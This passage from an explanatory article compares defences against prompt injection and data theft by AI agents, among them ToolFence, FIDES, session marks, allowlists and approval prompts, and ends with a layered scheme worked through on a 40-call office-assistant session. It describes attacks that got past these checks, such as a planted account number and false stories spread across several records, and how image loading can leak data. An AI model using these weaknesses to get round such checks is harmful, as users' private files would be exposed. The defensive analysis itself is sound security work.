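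On the AgentDojo benchmark with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On another benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system and 24.0% succeeded when it ran without the checks on arguments. Having a model judge every call instead let 7.0% of attacks succeed and required about three times as many model reviews.

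A separate test compared narrower and broader permissions, using 285 calls that the agent had no authority to make.

| What the permission specified | Unauthorised calls it let through |
|---|---|
| The tool | 89.1% |
| The source of the arguments as well | 81.1% |
| The stage of the task as well | 41.4% |
| The number of uses as well | 1.8% |

The permissions blocked none of the legitimate calls in this test. Most of the improvement came from checking the stage and the number of uses, which the software can do only if it remembers the session. The percentages don't show how common each kind of attack is, though, because the researchers added many calls that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier one.

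All five calls that got past the full system came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The check accepted the number because it came from an approved source. ToolFence also did worse against attacks that spread a false story across several records. These attacks succeeded 20% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The model that reviews new permissions may accept a false claim that a step is necessary if the claim appears in enough records.

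A product can ask a person only when a check like this fails, as Kolluri and colleagues designed PRUDENTIA to do.

### A session with 40 calls

A longer session for the office assistant shows how the choice of unit changes the number of prompts. The user asks it to compare several suppliers, update the budget and tell two of them the result. The assistant makes 40 calls in this order:

1. 10 reads of the user's private files
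2. 8 web fetches
3. 15 more reads of private files
4. 5 edits to the budget document
5. 2 messages to suppliers

Assume that only the user's colleagues wrote the files, outsiders can't open the budget document, and the document store keeps earlier versions.

| When the product asks | Prompts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before every call | 40 | Whatever a tired user approves without reading |
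| Before edits and messages | 7 | All 8 web fetches, which can send data out |
| Once, about the tool set | 1 | Everything after the session starts |
| Before outgoing calls, once both session marks are set | 9 | False figures in the budget |
| The same, but not for six fetches from safe listed addresses | 3 | False figures, and data sent to a listed address that isn't safe after all |

The number of prompts, nine, depends on the order of the calls. The first ten reads set the private mark. The first web fetch still runs without a prompt because the assistant hasn't yet read anything a stranger wrote. That page sets the untrusted mark, so the product requires approval for the other seven fetches and the two messages. If the assistant had searched the mailbox first, both marks would have been set before the first fetch, and there would have been ten prompts.

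If six of the seven later fetches go to addresses on the safe list, only one fetch and the two messages still need approval. If the first fetch is one of the six, four calls need approval. Being on the list means only that an outsider can't collect data from requests sent to that address. The pages there may still contain hostile text, so reading them sets the untrusted mark as usual.

Asking the user to approve edits and messages produces seven prompts, nearly as many as the nine from session marks, but five of the seven are for changes the user could undo. The nine prompts cover every tool call through which a stranger's text could cause the user's files to be sent out. Labels on individual pieces of data could remove even more prompts. Under rules like those of FIDES, none of the outgoing calls would need approval if the user had named all eight web pages and both recipients, and the model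 choosing the calls never read the pages.

Users may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, since the testers in Anthropic's study became less careful as prompts accumulated. But even early in a session, the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Cutting 40 prompts to three is therefore not enough if those three show only a command and two buttons. The request to send a message should also list the private files and outside pages the assistant has read, and show what the message would disclose.

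### A layered scheme

A developer can combine the units so that each one handles the risk it is suited to.

At set-up, software works out what the tools can do together. If the tools lack any of the three capabilities, the agent doesn't need approval prompts to prevent this kind of theft. If they have all three, the software turns on session marks and offers the user ways to reduce the risk, such as a list of permitted addresses. It repeats the analysis whenever a tool or an important setting changes. The user answers at most one question at this stage, about something they are able to decide.

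**While the agent runs**, calls that keep data inside the user's own systems go ahead. Once the session has both marks, every outgoing call, including web fetches and images in replies, needs a further check. An automated reviewer can make most of these decisions and leave the doubtful ones to a person.

Hossain and colleagues tested software that could support this division. It tracks which data went into each file and classifies an action as allowed, a violation or unknown. Blocking both violations and unknown cases reduced the number of runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with an explanation of what information is missing.

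Some outgoing calls shouldn't have an approval button. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is much harder to do by reflex than clicking a button.

A person should approve the exact call before an agent does anything irreversible, whatever the agent has read in the session. This covers payments, messages to outsiders and deletions without a backup. Anthropic likewise recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with auto mode on.

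In the 40-call session, each of the two messages is both irreversible and outgoing but needs only one prompt. The layered scheme therefore requires one decision at set-up and at most nine during the session, or three with the listed addresses. If the document store kept no earlier versions, each of the five edits would also need a prompt. An automated reviewer could take over the web fetches, leaving the user to approve only the two messages and any fetch it flagged as uncertain.

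The evidence for this scheme comes from separate tests of its parts, with different agents and attacks, so multiplying their success rates would not give a valid overall figure. The layers can also fail together. If the developer forgets that chat replies can load images, the set-up analysis will miss that way of leaking data, and the session check will never examine it.

The scheme also does little to keep false information out of changes that the user can undo. A supplier's website could still lead the assistant to enter a wrong price in the budget, and the user would not be asked about it. Asking about each of the five edits would bring back the prompts that people approve without reading. The product could instead show all five edits together when the assistant finishes, with the source beside each figure, and let the user accept or reverse them before anyone relies on the budget.
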